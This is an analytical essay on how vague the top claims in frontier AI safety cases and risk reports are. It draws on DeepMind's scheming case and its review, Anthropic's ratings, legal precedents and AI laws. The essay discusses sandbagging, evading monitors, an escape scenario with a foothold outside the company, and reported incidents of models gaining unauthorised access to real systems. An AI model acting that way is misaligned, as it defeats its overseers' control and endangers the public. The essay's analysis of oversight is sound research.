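In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The top claim is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They argue that a misaligned model would have to hide its actions as skilfully as the best humans to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning it knows what it is and what surrounds it, such as the systems that monitor it. They use tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

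This structure lets two fairly strong pieces of evidence support a very strong conclusion. If DeepMind were 90 per cent sure that the model lacked each ability, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 99 per cent sure that the model lacked at least one. But a single flaw could undermine both judgements. A model that deliberately performed badly in tests (known as sandbagging) could appear to lack both abilities while having both.

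*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop, so some of their objections concern departures from its rules, such as missing side-claims. They also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the case authors' confirmation bias. Their objections to the top claim concern what its words mean, so they don't depend on either choice.

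| Words in the claim | What the reviewers could not determine | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" | How large a loss counts | A $500 million loss might or might not refute the claim |
| "AI model X" | Whether this means the model alone or also its tools, memory and agent software | Tools and memory can supply information that the model lacks by itself |
| "Deployment Y" | Whether "internal deployment" covers DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | A fault in Google's products could affect billions of people |
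| "Could not" | How sure the authors are | The paper's abstract has "almost certainly incapable" instead |
| "Even if it was misaligned" | How anyone could test this condition | Tests may show only how a cooperative model behaves |

In another 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers had defined severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They excluded the crash of a self-driving car, included the permanent destruction of humanity, and left society to decide where to draw the line between them. ISO 26262 similarly leaves the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to societal moral concepts. The reviewers replied that society has no agreed threshold, so DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers.

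To continue, they had to supply their own definition. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, basing these figures on a British government risk scale and a New York law. Their appendix makes clear that any number of deaths above 100 counts, although the stated range, read literally, would leave out an incident that killed 2,000 people.

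The reviewers' definition of severe harm also weakens one of their own arguments. DeepMind's case rests partly on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers offer two counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software release. The CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' definition, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half their threshold.

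Both were also accidents. DeepMind's short defence of the claim is that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. The CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim if "cause severe harm" includes accidents, but not if it means only deliberate sabotage. The top claim covers severe harm of any kind, including accidents, but the defence supports it only for deliberate sabotage.

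The top claim in the diagram has a similar mismatch with the text, because it mentions no particular route to harm, while the paper repeatedly discusses "severe harm via scheming". DeepMind clarified the claim for the reviewers before they started, and they understood that the broad wording was intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. That makes the claim consistent, but it also means that the safety case has to cover mistakes by a model that isn't scheming.

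"Could not" expresses more confidence than "almost certainly incapable". Under either wording, if the model caused severe harm, that would show it had been capable of it. DeepMind acknowledges that it might be wrong only in the second wording, which doesn't indicate how likely that is. If "almost certainly" means 95 per cent, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the model could cause a disaster if it tried. Most people would find that alarming, but they might not if it meant 99.99 per cent.

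The reviewers call the condition "even if misaligned" untestable, which is too strong if the claim is about ability. Testers can instruct a model to hide its actions from a monitor. If it succeeds, it has the ability whatever its own goals are, and the claim is false. A failure supports the claim only if the researchers can also show that the model was really trying and not holding back. The reviewers found no proof that it was trying, which is a more serious problem than the wording of the condition.

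### What the DeepMind review establishes

The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not hide its actions as well as the best humans on the tasks DeepMind designed, but weak evidence that it lacks this skill in real use. Their verdict on situational awareness followed the same pattern. The evidence about real use is weaker partly because DeepMind mainly tested the language model by itself. The reviewers divided the deployed system into 11 components, including its memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work, and any of these could change what the model can do.

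They also argue that engineers normally have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Testing alone cannot show this, because 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure.

Whether that standard is fair depends on why DeepMind wrote the safety case. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment, but they still held it to the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind published the case mainly as research, demanding numerical risk targets and a full hazard log is too strict. A research paper would still need to define severe harm, because other researchers cannot test or improve a claim without knowing what it covers.

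The reviewers also praised the safety case. They considered the evaluations thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing them, and found the paper unusually open about the structure of its argument and some of the reasons it might fail. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply.

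DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for a model's immediate successors within four months. Using this period and the reviewers' definition, it could have written: "We are 95 per cent confident that, until 1 September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used only by DeepMind staff with the listed tools and monitors, cannot by scheming cause losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths in one incident." This invented wording answers most of the seven questions. DeepMind would then have to justify the 95 per cent figure, which would be difficult if the evidence about real use is as weak as the reviewers think.

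The reviewers spent four person-months finding that the claim lacked definitions, though they noted that many of the problems were evident on first reading, at least once they had pooled their notes. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before examining the evidence. A developer could likewise ask two colleagues to spend a day checking the top claim before anyone writes the supporting argument.

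### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic's reports on sabotage estimate how large the risk of severe harm is, rather than claiming that a model is incapable of it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4. It assessed the risk that a misaligned model, acting by itself, would play a large part in causing a later catastrophe, and rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) explained that Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold that would make such a report necessary, so no decision depended on it. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finalised the report on 26 October, so the evidence was at least two months old when the report appeared.

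In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible", excluding threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. This is a good example of a stated limit, because a reader can see that the rating does not cover terrorists who use the model.

METR has reviewed several of these reports, including the pilot and the one on Opus 4.6. In May 2026, it published an original and an updated version of its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covers all of the company's models (METR, 2026). The update accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and each version has an appendix listing the differences. METR also promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinions. Outsiders can therefore see how a claim changed during review, which they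 can't do when a company publishes only the final text.

The February report also contains supporting claims that are easier to test than the overall rating. One is that the models have limited opaque reasoning (reasoning that people cannot read) and limited abilities as agents. Anthropic bases this partly on the models' limited performance on long software tasks, so better performance would count against the claim. Anthropic is trying to improve its models at such tasks, and its progress is likely to make the claim false. DeepMind's reviewers raised the same concern about situational awareness, which makes a model both more useful and harder to control.

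Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, rates the model's alignment risk "very low". It bases this rating mostly on comparisons. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated "very low". Opus 5 shows no new concerning traits, and the covert abilities Anthropic observed did not make the company less confident. If the rating for Fable 5 was wrong, the rating for Opus 5 loses much of its support.

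The label can also stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates alignment risk "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic rated the risk for Opus 5 "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's blog post on the system card. These qualifications usefully disclose the direction of change, but without a number, nobody outside the company can tell how much the risk has risen or how far it can rise before Anthropic has to change the label.

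On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" alignment risk to "very low" to match the body of the document. The evidence had not changed. A reader who saw only the summary could not have noticed the mistake, because either label would have seemed compatible with the facts. If, for example, "low" had meant below 1 in 1,000 a year and "very low" below 1 in 100,000, the summary would have overstated the limit a hundredfold.

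Seven weeks later, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic did raise its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This does not strictly contradict the rating for Opus 5, because the report covers all of Anthropic's models, including an unreleased one called Model 2. But an outsider comparing the two documents cannot tell how much of the change came from Model 2 and how much from a reassessment of the other models.

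The same report revised a rating from February. Anthropic had discovered that it handled 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without the filters that block help with biological weapons, so it could no longer stand by its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The rating was vague, but it depended on the precise claim that the filters were working. The logs could show that this claim was false, and Anthropic published the result.

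### Capability thresholds and other claims

Anthropic's claims about specific abilities are more exact than its risk ratings. For example, a model crosses its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic determined that Opus 5 does not cross this threshold. It cited evidence that Mythos 5 is still the stronger model in this field, although Opus 5 performs comparably on automated tests and slightly better on some.

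The lower threshold, CB-1, covers helping people with a basic technical education make known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident about whether a model crosses this threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it does and applies the corresponding protections. This avoids having to claim that the model is unable to give such help, which would be hard to prove. Anthropic then has to show that the protections work, which can't be assumed given the missing filters.

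In the August report, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its AI research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Someone could refute this by measuring a doubling, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked without AI, so the answer depends on an estimate.

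If AI made writing code ten times faster and changed nothing else, researchers who used to spend 40 per cent of their time on code would finish their work in 64 per cent of the time, or 1.6 times as fast. Those who used to spend 60 per cent of their time on code would finish in 46 per cent of the time, or 2.2 times as fast. Whether the same tool meets the threshold can therefore depend on how researchers divide their time. Anthropic also reported that Claude writes a large majority of the code it adds to its products, but this figure doesn't show whether the threshold has been met unless the company also publishes how its staff divide their time.

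OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a different type of claim. It describes which models the company assesses, not how dangerous they are. The table compares only the wording of these claims, not the explanations elsewhere in the same documents.

| Claim | Property | Threshold | Confidence | Duration | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible" | Catastrophes that the model's own actions help to cause | No number | None given | None given | Strictly nothing; a catastrophe caused by the model would be strong evidence against it |
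| Anthropic: alignment risk from Opus 5 is "very low" | Harm from misaligned behaviour | No number, but a comparison with Fable 5 | None given | None given | Nothing definite; a mistake about Fable 5 would weaken it |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 does not cross CB-2 | Ability to replace rare weapons experts | A well-resourced team no longer needs such an expert | None given | None given | A realistic trial in which such a team succeeds without the expert |
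| Anthropic: AI has not doubled its research speed | Speed of AI research | Twice the speed without AI | "Does not yet believe" | The reporting period | A sound estimate of a doubling |
| OpenAI: its processes cover externally deployed frontier models | Which models OpenAI assesses | Legal definitions in California and the EU | Does not apply | Until OpenAI revises the framework | An externally deployed model that it did not assess |

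OpenAI's claim is the easiest to check, but it could be true even if every assessment were poor. It is also vague about models that OpenAI uses internally. When the risk comes from circumventing oversight, the processes apply to these models "in some cases". A reader who learned that an unreleased model had evaded its monitors could not tell from this phrase whether OpenAI should have assessed it.

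### Whether the agent incidents contradicted any claim

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure nine days earlier. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, and that they reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

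These incidents did not refute the rating "very low but not negligible", because it concerns contributions to a later catastrophe and no catastrophe is known to have followed. They are still relevant, because Anthropic's description of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 refers to autonomous actions and, as worded, does not require the model to have bad motives. A model that caused a disaster by breaking into a system to complete its assigned task would therefore count. It is hard to tell how strongly the incidents count against a "very low" rating, because a rating without a number does not imply how often a model would break into real systems.

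Anthropic has published no rating directly for cyberattacks. The blog rud.is (2026) points out that offensive cyber operations are not one of the four threat models in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, so its August report has no chapter, formal rating or threshold for them. Yet according to the blog, growing cyber ability is the biggest reason for the changes in the report. Anthropic's policy did not require a claim about cyber risk, so there was no such claim to contradict.

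The incidents also weaken some of the supporting evidence. The system card for Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging, malicious actions or evasion of oversight. The monitoring did find attempts to get round restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. That could still mean up to 5,000 attempts if Anthropic had monitored 50 million responses.

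As with Model M's behaviour document, a clean record is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. US Rep. Casar's office notes in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's incidents took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and one day before it published the system card for Opus 5. If monitoring catches nine in ten serious violations, a clean record is ten times as probable when there was no violation as when there was one. If it catches only two in ten, a clean record is just 1.25 times as probable, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

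The undetected incidents show that Anthropic could overlook serious violations for months, so it should publish how often its monitoring catches violations that testers plant on purpose. They do not show that its monitoring of Opus 5 was poor, because they happened in tests outside the company and not in internal use. The letter's suggestion that Anthropic's own systems might never have found them is a critic's inference.

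The August rating of "low" did not take account of the incidents. The report covers the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic began to look for the incidents eight days later. The earliest one happened within that period, but Anthropic did not know about it when the period ended. A reader who saw the rating on 14 August could easily have assumed that it reflected events that had been in the news for two weeks. A report of this kind should state its cut-off date next to the rating and add any later event that might change the rating.

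The clearest damage was to an assumption beneath the claims, that the test environment will contain a model tested with its safeguards off. In April 2026, DeepMind's reviewers had described a scenario in which a safety researcher gives an agent in a misconfigured test environment internet access, and the agent establishes a foothold outside the company. They listed stealth and situational awareness as helpful in this scenario, but not necessary. Anthropic's incidents began in much the same way, with a misconfiguration rather than exceptional skill at hiding.

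That makes DeepMind's theory that severe harm requires top human-level stealth less plausible but does not refute it. No incident is known to have caused harm close to the reviewers' definition of severe. The incidents also involved other companies' models, so they do not show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done the same.

A claim of "no risk" would have been easier to refute. For example, the UK AI Security Institute template that Feakins and colleagues criticise includes the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". One such attack would refute this claim, without anyone having to decide how low the risk was. If a developer had filled in the template for a model that later broke into real systems, the developer could only have defended the claim by arguing that the attack was not "novel", a word that would need its own definition.

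The template is a sketch for developers to adapt, and its wording may have been left for them to refine. But "no risk" claims more than any evidence could support, because tests cannot establish the absence of risk, and "very low risk" is vague enough that a developer may never have to withdraw the claim. A numerical limit on unauthorised access, such as at most one attempt per million tasks, could be refuted and would still be achievable.

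### Letting outsiders check the evidence

Outsiders can test a precise claim only if they can obtain the evidence. Anthropic redacts the public versions of some reports to avoid helping people misuse a model or revealing commercially sensitive information. In its April 2026 update on the alignment risk of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that its internal Stress-Testing Team can read the removed text, that some external reviewers will be able to, and that it will ask both groups whether the redactions are appropriate. This is better than omitting material silently, but other readers still have to trust reviewers the company chose.

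Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, consider the Mythos Preview release the most cooperative example they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations ran their own evaluations, but other researchers still cannot reproduce the results behind the safety claims. The paper calls this an "evidential inversion" because in most of machine learning, researchers must disclose more when a claim matters more, but the opposite often happens with safety claims about the most capable models.

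The proposal would require authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to list every safety claim, its scope, the evidence needed to evaluate it, and any uncertainty that restricted access creates. "The model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts in this test" is descriptive and would not be covered by itself, but it would be covered if the authors used it to argue that the model is safe enough to release. The rules would also apply to any paper that reports tests of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, so authors could not avoid them by calling a dangerous model small.

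How strong a claim authors could make would depend on who can see the evidence.

| Access to the evidence | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that anyone can rerun the test | The full claim |
| Controlled | The same material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | A strong claim with stated qualifications |
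| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, and not that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The restricted level would affect claims such as "this model cannot help anyone to build a biological weapon", where the tests might be dangerous to share. A developer who refused even confidential review could still describe its tests but could not cite them as support for release. The proposal would prevent developers from claiming more than anybody outside the company has been able to confirm. The public might then get the weakest statements about the worst dangers, but the evidence would be no weaker.

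A more practical limitation of the proposal is that companies publish most of their safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which they do not submit to conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the rules could still have an indirect effect, because system cards cite NeurIPS research and governments use peer-reviewed papers when they write standards. The proposal is not meant to regulate deployment itself.

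Reproducible tests also do not make a vague claim precise. DeepMind published its evaluations, so another team could rerun them and get the same scores, but still not know whether a $500 million loss would count as severe harm. The list of claims would help more here, provided conference reviewers rejected entries without definitions.

Customers have less access than conference reviewers would. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind review, observes that organisations using advanced AI could build their own safety arguments more easily if developers gave them a safety case for the model itself. Developers do not currently do this, so the hospital would have to base its claim about wheelchair users and stops without ramps on its own tests of the chatbot, and list the model's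 behaviour in other situations as an assumption.

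## Why top claims stay vague and what has made them more exact

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and the rewritten claim about Model M show that people can write fairly exact claims when they want to. Many top claims stay vague because exact claims can hurt the people who make them. A company that states how many injuries it accepts gives lawyers, journalists and regulators much more to use against it than one that says only that its product is safe.

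### A number in front of a jury

The economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to such figures. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a fatal car accident, varying the company's conduct between versions. His *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) describes the versions in more detail, along with a smaller second study.

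In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning the car's electrical system for $40 million, or $400 per car, but had decided against it. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. The participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, and then decided whether to award any and how much.

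| What the company did before the accident | Share who would punish it | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it believed the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared the cost with lives valued at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Compared the cost with lives valued at $3 million, the road safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, but the company did not use it (second study) | 89% | $3 million |
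| Did an analysis, and explained how similar ones had improved its cars (second study) | 76% | $1 million |

The company in the first row had only a vague belief that the risk was small. The company in the third row used the government's own method and received a median penalty ten times as large. At $3 million a life, the redesign would have brought $30 million in benefits at a cost of $40 million, so it failed an ordinary cost-benefit test. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it.

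The jurors were not necessarily confused. The redesign cost 1.33 times its benefit, so a British employer with the same figures would have had to pay for it even at a disproportion factor of 3. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, MacCoun argues that some explanations of the result involve biased thinking, while others involve a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame. MacCoun also doubts that hindsight explains the differences, because every participant knew about the accident.

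The experiment is limited as evidence about safety cases because participants judged a written scenario, and MacCoun warns that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it would be in a real trial. The study also varied the company's private analysis, not the wording of a public claim. Vagueness reduced the penalty but did not prevent it, since 85 per cent would have punished the company that did no analysis. The explanation in the last row may have helped, but if each group had about 100 people, a gap of nine points or more would occur by chance about one time in ten.

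### What the Pinto jury heard

People often cite the Ford Pinto as proof that juries punish companies for making cost-benefit calculations about safety. In May 1972, a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured, and the fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. Ford appealed, and the California Court of Appeal ruled against it in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

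Ford had compared the $137.5 million cost of a safer fuel system with its $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each death by burning at $200,000. According to Viscusi, the $200,000 came from typical court awards, and the analysis concerned fires after rollovers, not rear impacts, but it was still used in court to show Ford's disregard for life.

The appeal court's account of the facts relies on other evidence. Impacts at 21 mph had punctured the tank in Ford's own crash tests. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money. A 1971 report discussed what Ford would save by deferring even minimal fixes. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a 34 to 38 mph impact from a car the size of the one that hit Gray's. The court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the winning side, but the case still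 involved a known fault and a cheap remedy. It is therefore weak evidence that a jury will punish a company merely for putting a value on risk.

Whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous depends on the comparison, as with the shuttles. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports calculations by the law professor Gary Schwartz. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars a year, against 7.3 for small cars. But in a different analysis, its death rate from fires after rear impacts was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. The claim "as safe as other small cars" was therefore true of fires overall but probably false of rear-impact fires, the kind that killed Gray.

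General Motors (GM) provides better evidence that written analyses can hurt a company. A 1973 GM memo valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Lawyers later compared that figure with the $8.59 cost of moving the fuel tank of a Chevrolet Malibu. In 1999, a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to around $1 billion. Jurors at another GM trial kept repeating "they knew" about the company.

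Viscusi argues that such verdicts taught car makers to stop writing risk analyses. When GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, its 315-page investigation report mentioned no economic study of the fault, and GM had told its staff to avoid words such as "defect". A calculation would have favoured an earlier recall. Preventing the 13 deaths that GM then acknowledged was worth $118 million at the government's value of $9.1 million a life, and the recall would have cost about $100 million. The list of forbidden words is direct evidence that GM chose imprecise language about danger. The missing study doesn't prove that old verdicts were to blame, since GM had other problems with its safety culture.

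Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour. If a company followed federal methods and used the government's value for a life, it could present its analysis in its defence, but the injured person's lawyers could not introduce it separately. This would remove one reason for companies to stay silent about the risks they accept. It would also let the company decide whether the jury saw the analysis, so a patient hurt by a shuttle might never learn what risk the hospital had accepted.

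### Praise too vague to sue over

Vague language has a second legal advantage in the United States. Under the doctrine of "puffery", people cannot sue over praise so general or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. *"Higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats* (2026) describes an unsuccessful false advertising claim against a company that promoted a car seat's "advanced safety features" and "highest standard of safety". The court did not treat general statements about safety as enforceable promises. It also noted that judges disagree about Uber's claim to offer "the safest rides on the road". Some thought people could verify such a claim of superiority, while others found it too boastful or vague.

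Companies have won similar cases about transport. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that a Michigan court rejected an investor claim over GM's subsidiary Cruise, which had described its self-driving cars as "safer than a human driver". The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that a court in a case against Tesla dismissed the word "superhuman" as vague corporate optimism. After a train carrying hazardous materials crashed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, investors sued the railway company Norfolk Southern over seven statements about safety. The trial court held that four were puffery and the allegations about the other three were insufficient, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal.

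A careful reading of a claim can also protect the company that made it. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that judges ruled against the Tesla investors who appealed. The judges read Elon Musk as claiming only that a driver with Tesla's technology is safer than one without it, not that the technology drives more safely than a person.

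A company lawyer who reads these rulings has good reason to delete a number from a press release. Vagueness doesn't always protect the company, though, because a vague statement can still mislead if the speaker knows something that contradicts it.

### Why Boeing had to pay

On 27 November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Boeing had by then begun to redesign MCAS, part of the flight control software, after concluding that it posed a safety problem. The SEC (2022) charged Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, with misleading investors. Muilenburg agreed to pay $1 million, and NYU's database of enforcement cases lists a $200 million penalty for Boeing.

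The SEC compared Boeing's assurance about the 737 MAX with what the company knew when it gave it, and accused Boeing of failing to take reasonable care. This did not require ranking the 737 MAX against every other aircraft, so the approach works even when an assurance is too vague to test against accident rates.

The case is a weaker deterrent than the penalty suggests. Boeing settled, so no court decided whether its assurance was puffery. The SEC acted almost four years after the press release, and on behalf of investors, not passengers. Private lawsuits have had mixed results. In 2024, a judge let some investors' claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit*. In March 2026, a judge granted most of a motion to dismiss another investor suit, as A&O Shearman's *Northern District of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action*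 (2026) reports.

### Regulators who leave the number to the operator

Regulators have their own reasons to avoid exactness. Under goal-setting regulation, the operator proposes the criterion, so the regulator doesn't have to defend the deaths that a stated limit would allow. Viscusi points out that US agencies usually say their mission is to make food "safe", although it would be more accurate to say they hope to keep deaths from food-borne illness below 3,000 a year. An official who said this would have to explain why almost 3,000 deaths a year were acceptable.

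Some regulators publish figures, such as HSE's upper limits for the risk of death, but HSE treats its limits as guidelines. The UK government declined to set a collision rate for automated vehicles, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act leaves the provider to make the first judgement of what is acceptable.

The operator and the regulator can then each wait for the other to define acceptable risk. The hospital writes "acceptably safe" because the regulator has set no level, and the regulator accepts the phrase because the argument underneath looks thorough. Neither has lied, but the safety case still doesn't state how many patients may be hurt.

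### The Nimrod safety case

People who write a safety case to obtain approval also know the required conclusion before they begin. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined such a case, for the RAF aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

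*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, and quotes the verdict of Haddon-Cave's review that it was "riddled with errors". In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave said that the case produced a large amount of paper calling the aircraft safe when it clearly was not.

Haddon-Cave's review found that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. These included the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE still gave its customer the impression that it had completed the task. The unfinished list could not support a top claim that the Nimrod was safe, but the word "safe" did not reveal that work was missing.

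The widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" also made the approval weaker evidence of safety. If a team would approve 99 of 100 safe aircraft and 95 of 100 dangerous ones, its approval is only 1.04 times as likely for a safe aircraft as for a dangerous one, so the reader learns almost nothing from it. An independent adviser who shares the assumption adds little.

By December 2009, the government had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, audits that checked only the process, and "prior assumptions of safety". He had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the consultancy Risktec, lists the six principles he proposed for them: succinct, home-grown,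 accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

The name "Risk Case" would have reminded authors that they were looking for danger, but people still say "safety case". The six principles would have made claims easier to read and involved the people who operate the aircraft. None of them requires a limit that evidence could show to be wrong, so a short, clear Risk Case could still contain the claim that "the risks are tolerable" without explaining what that means.

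### The case for open terms

Some vagueness is useful. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, such as a 55 mph speed limit, from standards, such as a ban on "excessive speed". Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply because each driver, lawyer and judge has to work out what the words require. A rule is therefore usually cheaper overall when the same situation keeps recurring.

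Suppose a regulator would spend £500,000 working out an injury limit for hospital shuttles, and without one each hospital would spend £20,000 arguing about what "acceptable" means. Setting the limit saves money overall if more than 25 hospitals use it. For a single unusual vehicle, it is cheaper to keep the vague standard of "acceptable".

Rules also go out of date. The US fuel tank standard of the 1970s tested cars at 30 mph, and *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that the US road safety regulator did not announce an increase to 50 mph until 2000. In 2001 the regulator found certain Firestone tyres defective although they met its own testing standards. Monetary values go out of date even faster. The regulator valued a life at $3 million at the time of Viscusi's experiment, and transport officials were using $9.1 million by 2015.

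Open terms such as "misleading" can also cover conduct that nobody foresaw. The SEC could call the statement "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" misleading, even though no rule would have forbidden that exact sentence.

As with "unreasonable risk", these arguments are stronger for a law than for a safety case. An author who writes "acceptable" to allow for new facts could instead write "2 per million kilometres until 1 March 2028" and replace the limit when renewing the claim. Kaplow's distinction also shows that the hospital benefits if people settle the meaning of "acceptably safe" only after an accident, because it has already had the use of its approval by then, while the injured patient pays for part of the argument over the meaning.

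### Laws that define the harm

Recent laws on AI have made one part of a top claim more exact. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

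New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, the same open-ended term that the car industry's standards use. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be more like California's law.

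These definitions would have helped DeepMind's reviewers, who had to decide for themselves how much harm counted as severe. A loss of $500 million, for example, falls below the Californian threshold. But an author cannot take the threshold from one document and the evidence from another, because their definitions differ. An incident that seriously injured 60 people could count as catastrophic in California but would not meet the reviewers' definition of severe.

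SB 53 defines which harms count, but not how probable they must be for the risk to be "material". Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 60 people. The harm is clearly large enough, but the law doesn't specify whether that chance is "material". Large developers must publish how they define and assess their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they may set these wherever they like, so the company decides how much risk to accept.

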